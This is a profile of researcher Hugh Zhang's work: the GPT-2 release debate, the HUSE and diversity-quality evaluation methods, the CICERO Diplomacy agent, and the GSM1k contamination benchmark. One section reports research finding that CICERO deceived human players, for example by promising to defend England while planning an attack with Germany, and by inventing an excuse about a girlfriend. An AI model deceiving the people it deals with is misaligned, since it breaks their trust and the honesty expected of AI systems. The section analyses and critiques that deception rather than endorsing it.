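# Hugh Zhang on AI progress and how to measure it

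## Hugh Zhang, The Gradient and the 2019 case for releasing GPT-2

Hugh Zhang is an AI researcher who studies how to measure what language models can do and how to get better answers from them by using more computation on each question. He co-founded The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, and later worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. There he was first author of the study behind GSM1k, a set of new math problems that tests whether models' high scores reflect memorized questions. Much of his work relates to the problem that people outside an AI company have few ways to find out how good its models are, starting with a 2019 essay in which he asked OpenAI to publish a model it had decided to withhold.

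Zhang, a lifelong Go player, traces his interest in AI to the program AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol. After a gap year as a software engineer at Asana, he went to Stanford, where he worked in the natural language processing group and wrote an honors thesis in economics in 2020. According to his website, he was then a PhD candidate at Harvard, advised by the computer scientist David Parkes, then a researcher at Scale AI, and, as of April 2026, a member of technical staff at an unnamed "stealth AI startup". He also co-authored a 2022 project on the negotiation game Diplomacy. One online profile credits him with *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in the *Perspectives* section of The Gradient, but the byline there is Benjamin A. Spiegel's.

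### Language models and benchmarks

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer, so researchers take its logarithm, called the log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. If a model gives the two tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the phrase has a probability of 0.1 and a log-likelihood of about −2.3. A log-likelihood closer to zero means the model gave the text a higher probability. To get perplexity, researchers average the log-likelihood per token, flip the sign and exponentiate. The two-token phrase has a perplexity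 of about 3.2, which is roughly equivalent to choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step.

A model gets these probabilities from a collection of text called its training data. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that it assigns that text a higher probability. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score and compare models.

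### The Gradient

Students and researchers at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory founded The Gradient in 2017. The magazine is a non-profit run by volunteers, and its stated missions are to make it easier for anyone to learn about AI and to help discussion within the AI community. Its first editorial, *A Note from the Editors*, is dated January 1, 2018 in the magazine's archive. The editors complained that the best research was in dense papers, with few accessible introductions for the public, while the popular press fell back on science fiction. They planned to publish overviews of current research and opinion pieces by people in the field. The Gradient's fundraising page dates its launch to April 2018 and describes it as a platform for writers who don't yet have a popular blog or a large following.

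Zhang's early piece *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* (2018) gives some idea of how he weighs a threat. Berkeley researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had found a way to add inaudible noise to a recording so that speech-recognition software would transcribe whatever the attacker chose. Zhang called this alarming but argued that it would probably do less harm than attacks on systems such as a self-driving car's vision, because speech recognition is rarely the only control on anything critical and a voice assistant can take ten seconds to confirm a command. The attack also failed when a loudspeaker played the sound into a room. Zhang still didn't dismiss the threat, because attacks on image recognition had grown far more powerful within a few years and attacks on speech might do the same.

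### Zhang's argument

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in a post called *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could write several paragraphs of mostly coherent text. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale.

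Zhang answered in The Gradient with *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He agreed that misuse was worth worrying about but objected to withholding the model.

Zhang begins by dividing dangerous technologies into two kinds. Destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, engineered viruses and the atom bomb, act on the physical world. Deceptive technologies, such as deepfakes, Photoshop and the printing press, act on what people believe. He thinks most fears about the misuse of AI concern deception, with autonomous weapons as the notable exception.

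Zhang accepts heavy restrictions on materials and knowledge for destructive technologies. He also thinks half-measures fail, because if a lab merely declines to publish, someone else will find the same result within years or even months. Deceptive technologies, unlike bombs, work best on people who don't know they exist. Someone who has heard of speech synthesis will doubt a recording of Barack Obama speaking Chinese, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons won't save anyone from fallout. So Zhang would counter a deceptive technology by making its power as widely known as possible.

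Zhang uses Photoshop as his test case. Stalin had rivals he executed erased from photographs, and Zhang thinks this worked because few people then knew photographs could be altered. Photoshop, which he dates to 1988, later made photo editing easy enough for high school students. Thirty years on, society was more or less unscathed, which he attributes to everyone knowing about Photoshop. He expected the same outcome for synthetic voices, images and text.

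The case is weaker than it looks. Stalin's forgeries were effective partly because the public didn't know about retouching, but also because he controlled the press and imprisoned or killed people who might have contradicted him. The fact that one technology turned out fine also doesn't show that public awareness was the reason.

Zhang also made a narrower argument that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be dangerous. OpenAI's showpiece was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Zhang noted that OpenAI had chosen the prompt and picked the best of several attempts, and that nonsense is hard to spot in a story with an absurd premise. The sample still contradicts itself. The unicorns are named for their distinctive horn but have four horns, and their discovery is new in the prompt but two centuries old by the third sentence. Zhang took these slips as a sign that the model had no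 true understanding of what it wrote. Simple grammar-based programs had already produced postmodernist essays and mathematics papers that look right at a glance but mean nothing. He concluded that a malicious user could not directly use any of OpenAI's samples.

A correction at the end of the essay greatly weakens its complaint about cherry-picking. Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's creators, had pointed out that Zhang linked to the wrong page of raw samples. Zhang acknowledged that the right ones were much closer to the hand-picked stories, and changed the text. OpenAI had also disclosed that it chose the samples by hand, and estimated that about half of the attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit. The point about coherence still holds, since Zhang found similar flaws in the raw samples. But the cherry-picking was never much reassurance about misuse, because propagandists can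 also discard bad drafts.

Zhang thought releasing the model would spread awareness better than a paper would, because the public learns more from what people make with open code than from a research blog. His examples were a website of computer-generated faces and an AI-generated portrait that sold for nearly half a million dollars. His other two reasons for release had less to do with safety. First, researchers move faster when they can build on existing code instead of reproducing it, and he worried that other labs would copy OpenAI if it stopped sharing. Second, open code lets outsiders check extraordinary claims. He wrote that nobody would question OpenAI's word on GPT-2, but that OpenAI had earned this trust with earlier open work and other groups would lie.

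Zhang opens the essay by describing a flurry of media coverage about AI research that was too dangerous to release. If awareness protects people, OpenAI had just created a good deal of it by withholding the model, a tension Zhang doesn't address.

Zhang did allow for a delay. He argued that for a particularly dangerous deceptive technology, a short gap between publishing the paper and releasing the code would stop a quick attacker from using it before the public had absorbed the news. If OpenAI believed GPT-2 was such a case, he thought it should commit to a specific release date in the near future. This is a large concession, because it leaves only the timing of release in question for such cases.

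### What OpenAI did

OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and hadn't claimed to be sure of it. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what labs should publish. It also wrote that the public would need to become more skeptical of text online, which is the remedy Zhang proposed.

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, which MIT Technology Review described as a change of stance. It would publish progressively larger versions, pausing after each to look for harm, while outside partners studied the bigger ones in private. A model with 355 million parameters came out that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. This was close to Zhang's fallback position, a delay followed by release, except that OpenAI never fixed the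 date in advance.

Zhang's remark about rediscovery held up. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. His worry about other labs held up too. The company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington each decided against releasing a large model. OpenAI counted these decisions as evidence that labs can coordinate, but they were also the shift away from open research that Zhang had warned about.

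When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." It had seen discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that misuse was possible. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrow set of texts) to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI added that it could not be aware of every threat.

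The nine months without a known case support Zhang's argument somewhat, because they make the original alarm look excessive for this model. But the public had only the smaller versions during that time, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence about what would have happened if the full model had been released immediately.

### Awareness against cheap text

The most direct reply to Zhang, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), appeared in his own magazine. Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, wrote it and thanked Zhang, among others, for feedback.

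Part of the reply concerns how good GPT-2 was. Zhang had complained that OpenAI published no direct comparison with open models such as Google's BERT. Zelikman pointed to LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a model predicts a word from a long stretch of context. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 on it, compared with a previous best of 99 and roughly 1 to 2 for people. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the gain was small, 17.48 against 18.3, and Zelikman noted that 2 to 9 percent of the WikiText data overlapped with GPT-2's training data. Five years later, Zhang used GSM1k to look for this kind of overlap.

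Zelikman mainly objected to the comparison with Photoshop. He argued that people mostly use pictures to support what they say or write, whereas they use language to tell each other nearly everything. He worried less about fake news stories than about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Fake comments in favor of ending US net neutrality rules had been easy to spot because nearly all followed the same template. Human astroturfers vary their wording, but they cost money. A language model could produce endless short, varied comments for almost nothing, and short comments are less likely to contain the kind of slip Zhang found in the unicorn story.

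This seems right, and it concerns the central point of Zhang's case. A reader who suspects that a photograph is fake can look for another source. Astroturfing doesn't require readers to believe any single comment, because the comments only have to seem to come from many people. Even a reader who knows all about language models can't tell how many of the commenters are real, and ignoring every comment means ignoring the real people too.

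The experiments OpenAI reported also count against Zhang's view that GPT-2's text was too poor to misuse. In August, OpenAI reported that Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University had shown people news articles, and in one group 72 percent judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate how a disinformation team would work. In a later Cornell survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

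These figures compare synthetic articles with real ones, and larger models with smaller ones, so they don't test Zhang's claim that awareness protects people from synthetic text. Testing it would require comparing readers who know that machines can write such articles with readers who don't, preferably over months, since the effect of a warning may wear off. Without that comparison, the claim rests on the analogy with photographs.

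Detection software could help readers decide what to doubt, but in 2019 it was not accurate enough. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 percent of the time, and its own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output. On a site with a million human comments, a detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing would flag 50,000 of them, while one that wrongly flagged 0.01 percent would flag 100.

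Costs have since fallen, as Zelikman worried they would. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the price of running the cheapest GPT-4-class model, which is far more capable than GPT-2, fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. Zhang's point about incoherent unicorns applied to GPT-2 but not to its successors, which leaves only the argument from awareness.

Zelikman considered verified identities, networks of trusted contacts and longer posts as substitutes for it, but found problems with each. He accepted that governments and large companies could build their own GPT-2 whatever OpenAI did, and agreed with Zhang that people need to know a technology exists in order to counter it. He would have supported a delay of some months if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the consequences in that time, but he didn't. Zhang's delay only had to last until people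 had heard about the technology, which is a much easier condition to meet.

### OpenAI's open models since then

After GPT-2, OpenAI published no open-weight language model for almost six years. (Open weights are trained parameters that anyone can download and run; the training data and code may stay private.) Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in March 2025 that it would resume publishing them, and heise online reports that OpenAI postponed the release in July over security concerns. OpenAI released two models under a permissive license in August, as its *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes, and two variants for labeling content in October.

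OpenAI's stated reason was mostly commercial. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, said that developers, businesses and governments had asked for open models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build such models, quotes Lightcap's remarks in *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases* (2025), and they contain nothing like Zhang's argument about public awareness. Lambert's October 2026 lecture, *Open Language Models*, included a timeline of key open-weight models in which gpt-oss was still OpenAI's only entry. The main GPT models are available only through an API, which lets outsiders send text to the model and get answers back without having the weights.

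Zhang ended his essay hoping that 2019 would not be the year machine learning turned from an open system into a closed one. As of September 2026, the top four models on the index Mozilla uses were closed, and the next four were open and about four months behind. Mozilla also examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Anyone can run those models, but outsiders mostly can't check which texts or test questions they were trained on.

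## Early research: judging generated text and playing Diplomacy

In his GPT-2 essay, Zhang judged the model by reading samples of its writing. A reader can spot bad text this way but will often miss a lack of diversity, which means that the model's outputs for the same task differ little from one another. For example, a chatbot that always answers "I don't know" sounds reasonable in any one exchange. Human raters would also approve of a program that copied sentences from its training data.

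Perplexity has roughly the opposite weakness. Researchers compute it on human writing that the model hasn't seen, so a model scores badly if it gives a low probability to things people actually write. But sometimes producing gibberish barely hurts its score. The measure can also be absurdly harsh, since an otherwise perfect model that couldn't produce one of the test sentences would have infinite perplexity.

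Many researchers reported both kinds of score, but they computed perplexity for a model that sampled freely and had people rate text from beam search, a procedure that looks for the most probable output. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* that this made a model's output look both varied and well written when it could only be one at a time.

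### HUSE

Their alternative was a single score called HUSE, short for Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation. HUSE is twice the error rate of the best possible classifier at telling human sentences from machine sentences in an equal mix. If the model writes exactly as people do, the classifier is wrong 50 percent of the time and the score is 1. A classifier that is wrong 20 percent of the time gives a score of 0.4, and one that is never wrong gives 0. Gibberish lowers the score because it is easy to identify as machine-written. Missing variety also lowers it, because a sentence the model would almost never write almost certainly came from a person.

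Nobody has the best possible classifier, but Hashimoto and colleagues proved that it needs only two numbers per sentence, the sentence's probability under the model and its probability in human writing. It labels a sentence "human" whenever the human probability is higher. Researchers can compute the model's probability directly. The team estimated the human probability by asking 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical each sentence was and averaging their ratings. On Reddit comments, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often a sentence occurred.

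The team took 100 human and 100 machine sentences for each system and plotted each one by its average rating and its log-likelihood divided by its length. A simple classifier then labeled each sentence as human or machine based on its 16 nearest neighbors on the plot.

The score also splits into quality and diversity. Running the classifier on the human ratings alone gives the quality score, HUSE-Q. If the classifier does better when it also gets the model's probabilities, the authors attribute the improvement to missing variety. The diversity score, HUSE-D, is therefore 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

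Most of the experiments varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors likely tokens. At temperature 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. At 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two tokens become about 0.94 and 0.06.

| Task | How the system produced text | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | Temperature 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
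| Headlines for news stories | Temperature 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines for news stories | Temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Replies to Reddit comments | Temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Replies to Reddit comments | Temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings | Temperature 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Story endings | Retrieved from training data | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

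(The authors report a diversity of 1.02 for news sentences, but their formula gives 0.98.)

The results for generated headlines show most clearly what human ratings miss. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raised quality from 0.58 to 0.92, so a classifier using only the ratings was wrong 46 percent of the time, close to guessing. Adding the model's probabilities cut its error rate to 13 percent. For a story about the Buffalo Bills firing their president, crowdworkers gave the same rating to the machine's headline and the real one, "NFL's Bills shake up front office." But the model would almost never have produced the real one, because "front office" is an unusual term for a president and general manager.

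The diversity score is less useful when quality is very poor. HUSE can't fall below zero, so the story endings, with a quality score of 0.15, could not have had a diversity score below 0.85. Their score of 0.91 is therefore weak support for the paper's conclusion that sampling at temperature 1 is always diverse. Most of the machine's sentences could already be identified by their poor quality, so a lack of variety could do little to make them easier to identify.

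HUSE can show that a model is bad but not that it is good, since a classifier with better information might still distinguish its text from human text. It also requires the model's probabilities, so outsiders can't compute it for a model if its owner provides only the text it generates.

### Comparing models at equal diversity

Several decoding methods make a model favor likely tokens, and each gives up some diversity for quality. The temperature results raised the question of which method gets the most quality for a given amount of diversity. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020), presented at a workshop in 2021, compared the methods directly.

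They measured diversity by entropy, the average negative log-likelihood of the texts a system produces. A system that always writes the same text has an entropy of 0, while one that picks evenly among four texts has an entropy of about 1.39. They treated the goal as quality plus weighted entropy. The weight should be large for chatbots and small or zero for translation. HUSE rewards a model for matching its reference text, which is usually human writing, including its mistakes. The new framework dropped that requirement, so a model could in principle do better than people.

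The team used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They gave it the first 20 words of each of 48 texts and had it write exactly 30 more tokens. Besides temperature, they tested top-k sampling, which allows only the k most likely tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling, which allows only the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability. Crowdworkers saw five continuations of the same text at a time and rated each from "Terrible" to "High Quality." The team turned these ratings into more than 38,000 pairwise comparisons.

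The three methods were about equally good at high diversity, but at low diversity nucleus sampling did best, followed by top-k and then temperature. Sampling straight from the model produced the most varied and lowest-quality text. The raters agreed with each other only weakly, scoring about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ranking is still fairly credible, because two separate groups gave consistent results when they rated the same 150 sets of continuations in a trial.

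Zhang and Duckworth's team also tested whether people prefer the text to which a model assigns the highest probability. Across 100 sentences, people's ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern the team called the likelihood trap. For a 30-token text, that turning point is a perplexity of about 7. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons' start to the 2015 season, a sensible continuation had a log-likelihood of −74, while one at −14 mostly repeated the prompt. Other researchers had already seen highly probable text become repetitive, but this team measured the relationship between likelihood and ratings across the whole range. The turning point is only a rough estimate because it comes from 100 sentences and one model.

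Fewer than 0.5 percent of randomly sampled texts were beyond the turning point, so ordinary sampling rarely runs into the trap. Beam search runs into it much more easily because it looks for the most probable text.

The authors then used this finding to design their own method, selective sampling, which generated whole passages, discarded those beyond the turning point and favored the more probable of the rest. It did worse than every other method at the same diversity, probably in part because they used the same cutoff for every prompt. For some prompts, this removed nearly half of the samples, including the better ones. Choosing likely tokens one by one also seems to improve text in ways that a passage's total probability doesn't capture, which is probably another reason. Raters preferred text sampled at temperature 0.7 to text of equal likelihood sampled straight from the model.

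Entropy is an imperfect measure of diversity because a model that phrases one idea in a hundred ways can score as well as a model with many ideas. Zhang later co-authored PlanSearch, a code-generation method that addresses this lack of diversity in ideas.

### Diplomacy and CICERO

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling a European power just before the First World War. They compete for territories called supply centers, and whoever controls a majority wins. Before each turn the players negotiate in private, two at a time, and then everyone moves at once. A unit can support another player's unit, so players need allies, but their promises aren't binding.

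Programs had mastered chess and Go largely by playing against themselves. This works less well in Diplomacy, because a program that has only played copies of itself may develop habits that baffle human allies. Only imitating people also fails. Players in the game records mention an agreement to leave Paris mostly when there was one, so a purely imitative program might leave Paris if an opponent invented such an agreement.

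CICERO, which Meta (2022) announced in November of that year, combined imitation with planning. The system worked in four steps:

1. It predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
2. It refined these predictions with a planning algorithm called piKL, which looks for moves with a high expected payoff but penalizes moves that people would be unlikely to make. From the result it chose an intent, meaning a planned set of moves for itself and for the player it was addressing.
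3. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which Meta had trained further on messages from about 40,000 online games, wrote several candidate messages to fit the intent.
4. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or would hurt CICERO's position.

Intents made CICERO's messages noticeably better. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the *Science* paper on CICERO by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports that experts judged unfiltered messages from 126 game situations. They found 93 percent of the messages written with intents consistent with the planned moves, compared with 83 percent for a version that had the board but no intents.

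Meta entered CICERO in 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022 without telling the other players that it was a program. CICERO's average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. The games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, and CICERO's developers suspected that this time pressure helped its mistakes go unnoticed.

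These scores show that CICERO won, but not that it won by negotiating. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) examined this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. CICERO won 20 of their 24 games, but its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games by chance. Humans adopted 10.9 percent of the moves CICERO suggested that they hadn't already planned, compared with 21.1 percent of such suggestions from other humans. In 180 further games among copies of CICERO, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centers, while the most useful form of messaging added about 0.2, which was not statistically significant. Copies may need messages less than people do, but both results suggest that CICERO won mainly through tactics.

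Zhang is one of the *Science* paper's 26 authors. In its contribution statement, Bakhtin and colleagues list him among 19 people who developed the algorithms, code and experiments, but not among those who wrote the paper. They don't specify his part in the development.

His role is clearer in an earlier paper on which he was first author, *Equilibrium Finding in Normal-Form Games Via Greedy Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Lerer and Brown, 2022). The paper is about finding equilibria, situations in which no player can gain by deviating alone. A standard way to find one is to have simulated players play a game repeatedly, each favoring the actions with the most regret, meaning those that would have earned higher payoffs in earlier rounds. Their average play then approaches an equilibrium. Earlier methods fixed in advance how much each round counted toward the average. The paper's method, "greedy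 weights", gives each new round the weight that minimizes total regret at that point. In random seven-player games it converged several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, it needed only a third to a half as many rounds. The worst-case guarantee stayed the same, and some older methods were still faster in two-player games small enough to compute exact average payoffs instead of sampling moves. CICERO's planning used a different method, piKL.

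### The dispute over deception

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." Mike Lewis, one of the authors, went further in a remark quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, writing that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab." On Reddit, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, said that CICERO might change its plan after discussing it but did not intentionally lie.

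Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *AI Deception* after reviewing the game transcripts. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. A change of mind can't explain this, because the plan with Germany came before the promise to England. In another game, after a ten-minute outage, CICERO told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

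Meta didn't contest the finding when the news agency AFP asked about it, according to Briefly's *AI systems are already deceiving us*. The company said CICERO was "purely a research project" and that it had no plans to use the work in products.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs to pursue a goal other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. The North Sea episode clearly meets that definition. Their description of CICERO as planning a fake alliance in advance is harder to reconcile with its design, because CICERO didn't model how its messages would affect a relationship during a game.

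But the design gave much weaker protection than Lewis's remark suggests. CICERO tied its messages to its own planned moves only for the current turn, and for later turns it relied on a model that imitated human players, who often break their word. It also recalculated its plans after every message, so a promise that was accurate when sent could be out of date minutes later. Meta also deliberately built in some concealment, because one of the filters blocked messages that would reveal a damaging amount about CICERO's plans.

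The description of CICERO as "largely honest" is easier to defend, at least in comparison with people. Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to compare players' stated plans with their actual moves. CICERO broke a commitment in 0.76 percent of its messages to humans, compared with 1.5 percent of messages between humans. The humans, who knew that a program was playing, still marked 14.4 percent of CICERO's messages as lies, about twice the rate for messages from other people. These counts are rough, since only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real. The software also checked only promises about specific moves, so it could miss a false offer of alliance.

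## GSM1k: testing whether math scores reflect memorized questions

In 2021, OpenAI published GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It became the standard test of elementary mathematical reasoning for language models, and by April 2024 developers were reporting scores above 95 percent for the best models. But GSM8k's questions and answers are online, and developers train their models on text from the internet. If benchmark questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data, which researchers call data contamination, a high score may partly reflect memory.

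Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, but they can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them. Benjamin Recht and three colleagues did this for image classifiers in 2019, building new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues applied the method to GSM8k with a new test called GSM1k. They treated a lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8k as a sign that a model had overfit to GSM8k.

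The comparison only works if GSM1k and GSM8k are equally hard. If GSM1k were slightly harder, even models that had never seen GSM8k would look overfit.

### Building a matching test

Scale AI paid annotators in the United States $20 to $25 an hour, about $180,000 in total. Each annotator saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one that took a specified number of steps to solve. Annotators could not use chatbots or paraphrase the examples. In one of the new problems, a street performer breaks three guitar strings a week, which cost $3 each, and the model has to work out the cost over a year ($468).

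The annotators wrote 2,108 problems. Other people then solved them without seeing the answers, and the team threw out any problem where the two answers differed, which left 1,419. A quality audit reduced these to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8k's, and large numbers are harder for models, so the team discarded more problems until the answer sizes matched as closely as possible, which left a final set of 1,205.

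Some mismatch between the two tests could easily have survived this process. The team estimated the number of steps by counting calculator tags in GSM8k's solutions, and acknowledged that this was a rough guide to difficulty. Different people also wrote the two tests. For GSM8k, OpenAI hired freelancers on Upwork and later used the labeling company Surge AI, according to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025).

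Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could tell GSM1k from GSM8k by showing 19 annotators sets of five problems, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and rewarding them for finding the GSM1k problem. The annotators were right in 21.83 percent of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine.

The check on difficulty was weaker. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems, which suggests that GSM1k is slightly easier, if anything. But they solved only about 60 problems in total from each test, and their results varied enough that GSM1k could still be about a tenth harder.

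The team also tested GPT-2, from 2019, and GPT-NeoX-20B, which came out in 2022 but was trained on older text. Neither should have seen GSM8k, and each scored about the same on both tests. GPT-2's scores are almost no evidence that the tests are equally hard, though, because it solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems on either one and would have failed a much harder test too.

### The gaps

The team gave each model five worked examples from GSM8k's training set and took the last number in its response as the answer. They also tried a prompt with examples from outside GSM8k. The table shows some of the 63 models. A positive gap means the model did better on the public test.

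| Model | GSM8k (%) | GSM1k (%) | Gap in points, standard prompt | Gap in points, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 medium 128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.1 | 55.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
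| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 75.0 | 0.9 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

(The scores are for the standard prompt. Some gaps differ from the subtracted scores by 0.1 because of rounding.)

Comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with Llama 3 8B Instruct gives better evidence against the idea that GSM1k is just harder than GSM8k than any of the checks on difficulty do. The two models had nearly the same score on GSM8k, but on GSM1k GPT-3.5 lost about one point and Llama lost six. If GSM1k were just harder, both should have dropped by similar amounts.

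Some gaps this size would appear by chance, because each test is only a sample of possible questions. For a model that gets a fraction p of the questions right, the standard error of the gap is

√( p(1 − p)/1,205 + p(1 − p)/1,319 ),

where 1,319 is the number of questions in GSM8k's test set. At 80 percent accuracy this is about 1.6 points, so a gap has to exceed about 3.1 points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. At 50 percent accuracy the threshold is 3.9 points, and at 95 percent it is 1.7. With the standard prompt, 17 of the 63 models had significantly higher scores on GSM8k, far more than chance would normally produce. (The paper's own p-values look twice as strong as they should, because the authors label them two-tailed but the numbers are one-tailed.)

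Zhang and colleagues concluded that the Phi and Mistral families were overfit at almost every size, while frontier models showed little or no sign of overfitting. The evidence for Phi is fairly good, since four of the six Phi models had significant gaps. The evidence for Mistral is much weaker, because nine of the company's ten models did better on GSM8k than on GSM1k, but only Mistral Medium's gap was significant. That consistency is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every model answered the same questions, and a GSM1k set that happened to be harder would have lowered all their scores on it.

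The choice of prompt also matters a lot. With the alternative prompt, only two Phi models and none of Mistral's own models had significant gaps. Five of the 63 models had significant gaps with both prompts: Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd, Cohere's Command, Xwin-Math-13B and Phi-1.5. The authors said the general pattern held across prompts, which seems right for the most overfit models but not for whole families.

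The largest reported drop also shrank. An early version of the paper reported drops of up to 13 percent, Zhang gave a figure of up to 10 percent in his May 2024 thread announcing the study, and the largest drop in the final results is 8 points. Between versions, GSM1k went from 1,250 problems to 1,205 and the models' scores changed. Xwin-Math-7B originally scored 52.9 percent on GSM8k and 42.8 on GSM1k, a drop of 10.1 points. In the later results it scored 55.2 and 49.2, a drop of 6.0. GSM8k itself hadn't changed, so the team probably reran the models as well as revising the GSM1k questions.

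Zhang has stressed that an overfit model isn't necessarily a bad one. Phi-2 solved just over half of GSM1k. One version of Phi-3 mini had a gap of 4 points but solved 74.8 percent of the new problems, slightly more than DBRX Instruct, which has almost 35 times as many parameters. These models could do grade-school math, though not quite as well as their GSM8k scores implied.

### How much of the gap is memorization?

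A gap doesn't show how a model came to do better on GSM8k. To look for memorization, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the GSM8k test questions, using

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it, and c is the number of characters. Dividing by characters makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. A question of 200 characters with a total log-likelihood of −100 scores −0.5. If a model had seen the question in training, the score should be closer to zero.

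Models with higher likelihood scores tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship is weaker than the abstract implies. The text of the final version reports a rank correlation of 0.36, while the abstract gives 0.36 as r², the square of a correlation, which would mean a correlation of 0.6. If the correlation is 0.36, r² is 0.13, and the likelihoods would account for about 13 percent of the variation in the models' rankings.

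The other statistics support the smaller correlation. An earlier version had the same confusion over a value of 0.32, which it reported with a p-value of 0.03 and a Kendall's tau (another measure of rank agreement) of 0.28. Those numbers fit a correlation of 0.32 across 40 or 50 models. If 0.32 were r², the correlation would be 0.57 and the p-value would be far smaller.

Even this correlation doesn't have to come from memorization, because a model trained on a lot of math will assign a higher probability to any math problem. Comparing each model's likelihoods on GSM8k with those on GSM1k would have controlled for this.

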